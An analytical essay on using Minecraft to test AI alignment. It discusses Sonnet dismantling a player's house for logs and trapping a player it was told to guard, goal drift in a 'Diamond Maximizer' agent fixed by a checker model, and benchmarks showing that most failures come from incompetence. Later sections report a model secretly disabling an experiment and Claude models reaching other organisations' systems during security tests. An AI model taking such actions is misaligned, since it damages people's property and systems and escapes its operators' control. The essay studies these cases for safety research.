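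The AI would first have to learn to play well. Under the proposal, its training could include goals that a program can check, such as filling a chest with gold or getting 100 villagers into one area. It would get no feedback on whether other players were enjoying themselves or whether a waterfall looked pretty. The test would then show whether good behaviour learned elsewhere carried over to Minecraft without being taught there. For example, it could show whether the AI would avoid chopping down a friend's treehouse, which people know not to do even if they have never played the game.

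One objection to treating the two stories as examples of misalignment is that the agents people use in Minecraft can do far more than they can sense. A command took logs from the house, whereas a human player would have had to walk up to the wall and would have noticed what it was. Models might have fewer accidents of this kind if they had a human player's screen and controls. The objection is probably right about the house, but it is less convincing about the bodyguard, because Sonnet knew that a player was inside the ring of blocks. Agents outside games often have the same imbalance, as when a program deletes a folder without opening any of the files in it.

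Another objection is that models recognize Minecraft as a game, and in a game it is sometimes fine to be a bit of a jerk. But companies sell these models as helpful assistants, and an assistant that plays pranks on its own initiative would fail by the company's own standard. This reply works for Sonnet, which answered the players like an eager employee, but it doesn't help much with Robinson's villager experiment, where a person asked for the cruelty.

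Minecraft is also all over the internet, so a model's training data almost certainly includes examples of considerate and inconsiderate players. An agent that leaves the treehouse alone may only be imitating its training data. Defenders of the test accept this but answer that a model that behaves badly in a familiar setting will probably do worse in a strange one. If so, a failure is much more informative than a pass. A more ambitious answer is to build a series of games, with each level less like the training data than the last. Researchers might then report that a model trained on games up to level 3 still behaved well at level 6 but not at level 7. People would need clear moral intuitions about every game, which rules out screens of random pixels, and it's unclear how to measure the levels.

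Some people doubt that watching an agent play can ever show whether it grasped the spirit of a request, and they would also want to examine the model's reasoning or internal workings. Checking whether the treehouse is still there may be enough to decide whether to let the agent onto the server, but it isn't enough to predict what the agent will do elsewhere.

The remaining dispute is about tasks such as "stay within this area". A short program could check the coordinates of every action and block any that fell outside, except in awkward cases such as a river carrying the character away. Critics conclude that a boundary is just another rule of the game, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, and that keeping to it takes skill but has little to do with understanding people. The other side points out that much everyday safety work involves keeping a system within limits, such as preventing a chatbot from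 giving out drug recipes. Both positions are reasonable, but the critics seem right about the two stories, since nobody had set a boundary around the house.

### The diamond maximiser

One real experiment had a boundary of this kind. In *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, Michael Andrzejewski described a project that he and Melwina Albuquerque entered in a hackathon held by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. He used his own software, not Mindcraft. The prompt told a language model that it was an all-powerful god named "Diamond Maximizer", whose purpose was to fill an area of 100 × 100 × 320 blocks with diamond. It was to leave everything outside that area alone. The goal closely resembles that of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

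The agent worked mainly with the game's fill command, which changes at most 32,768 blocks at a time. The area holds 3.2 million blocks, so the job takes roughly a hundred commands even if none are wasted. After each batch of commands, the software prompted the model to continue. The goal stayed at the top of the prompt, but below it the model could see only its last ten actions.

In early attempts, the agent tried anything that might produce diamonds, including chests full of them. Some of its commands affected places outside the boundary, and the game crashed. Andrzejewski rewrote the prompt to steer the agent towards the fill command. This largely solved that problem but revealed that the agent drifted away from placing diamonds over time. For the first five to ten actions, it placed only diamond blocks. In several trials, it began placing diamond ore, which is rock with some diamond in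 it, at about action 14. At action 22, it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it drifted further, until it seemed to be building a castle out of gold, glass and other materials.

Andrzejewski called this goal drift, a gradual move away from the stated goal over many actions. Every prompt included the goal, so the agent can't simply have forgotten it. He hypothesizes that the drift starts by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so sooner or later the agent writes "diamond_ore" instead of "diamond_block". That command then appears among the last ten actions shown to the model, which tends to continue the pattern. By the time the first mistake drops off the list, newer ones have been added. The same process could easily lead from diamond ore to gold ore, and then to other valuable-looking blocks.

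This is plausible, but the instruction to use its power "creatively" may also have influenced the agent, since a castle is more creative than a solid block of diamond.

Goal drift is almost the opposite of what Bostrom feared, which was a machine that can't be talked out of making paperclips. This agent drifted from its goal after about a dozen actions, with nobody talking to it. Goal drift also differs from the bodyguard and house stories, in which Sonnet stuck to its task but caused trouble by the way it carried it out.

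To fix this, Andrzejewski added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which periodically checked the agent's actions and restated the goal if they had strayed from it. Haiku kept no memory between checks, so it had no series of earlier mistakes to continue. None of the five initial attempts had filled the area, but all five attempts with the second model did. Andrzejewski reports that the method worked with several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

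Ten runs is a small sample. A system that succeeds half the time would get five out of five about once in 32 tries. The prompt also changed between the first runs and the last, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checker. Andrzejewski writes that the checker eliminated goal drift completely, but also that it struggled to recognise subtle drift, which is not quite consistent. At first, neither model detected that some commands reached beyond the boundary. People did no better, because the agent had usually moved on before they could react.

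Haiku was a simple version of the verifier that Seth Lazar proposed after the house story. Its job was easier because it could compare each action with a written goal, while Lazar's verifier would have had to catch Sonnet breaking a rule that nobody had thought to write down.

### How much incompetence explains

White and colleagues' collaboration benchmark is the best evidence that many alarming scenes in Minecraft are just bad play. It tests agents on 90 cooking, 100 crafting and 30 building tasks, and even the best model of the time often failed.

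Success rates in cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. The logs show that the agents failed because they coordinated poorly. In one failed attempt at a cake, Andy kept asking Jill for sugar cane that Bob had collected, then went looking for more in a world that had none left. In another run, Jill had the coal for a campfire but couldn't see the plan, which Andy had. Andy never asked for the coal, and Jill thought they needed to make charcoal.

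Some of the building runs would look like sabotage on video, because one agent would put down a layer of stone and the others would completely destroy it. But this only lowered their own score. The researchers saw this more often when the agents had more to remember.

That suggests we can roughly tell incompetence from misalignment by asking whether the damage helped the agent with its task. Destroying a teammate's floor didn't help. Taking logs from a house did, because Sonnet needed logs, and so did walling in a player it was supposed to protect from monsters. Incompetence therefore doesn't explain either of the viral stories, though ignorance might still explain the damage to the house.

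Training also helps. After a small Llama model failed every crafting task, White and colleagues trained it on records of a larger one's successful runs. Its success rate rose to 28%, well above GPT-4o's. The small model had evidently lacked skill, so its earlier failures can be explained without assuming it had a different goal.

Newer models play better but still fail easily. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that see the game as images, on tasks chosen to need little special knowledge of Minecraft. The easiest tasks have one step, and the harder ones have up to four, including some steps that the instructions leave out. For example, an agent told to mine a certain block may have to work out that it needs a tool first. Each attempt lasts three minutes of game time.

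| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% |

Across all multi-step tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 23.9% of the time. When Ju and colleagues had people sort its failures by cause, getting lost was the most common. Only about a tenth came from misidentifying the goal, the category closest to misalignment, and even those were misunderstandings rather than attempts to pursue a different goal. The agents saw the game as a human player does and still got lost, which weakens the hope that such a view would solve most problems. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the scores are probably out of date.

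*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) introduced a benchmark for teamwork under time pressure and found large performance gaps in current models. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (2026) reused the Mindcraft benchmark but kept GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how newer models would do on it.

None of these benchmarks measures the kind of damage described in the viral stories. Like Mindcraft's log-collecting task, *MineExplorer* mostly checks whether the agent achieved the required result. But its software can also count the objects inside a given box-shaped region, so a researcher could in principle use it to check that a house still had all its blocks at the end.

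### Narrow pursuit of a task outside games

It matters whether Sonnet knew that people would object to what it was doing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study of staged workplace scenarios, distinguishes between a model that made an ordinary mistake and one that understood it was in conflict with its operator and pursued its own goal anyway. In one simulation, a model secretly disabled part of an experiment to which it had objected. Nothing reported about Sonnet in Minecraft comes close to that, since it was trying to do what the players had asked.

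Four real incidents that Anthropic assessed in a 2026 publication offer a closer parallel. In each, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic identified a recurring recklessness, which it defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises.

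That description would fit the bodyguard quite well, though the stakes and instructions were different. The models in the security tests had been told to attack something, while Sonnet had been told to protect someone. The models in the tests also had more warning, but Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. This makes it less comforting to hear that a model thought it was only in a game, although on a Minecraft server that is true.

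Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures and put more of the blame on the models only after analyzing the records more fully. Nobody has published records of the Minecraft sessions that would allow the same analysis.

One of the four cases resembles the house story. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. Sonnet's collecting command also selected blocks by name, although that matching was automatic and Sonnet may never have known about the house. When Anthropic reran parts of the security test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model being tested went ahead much less often.
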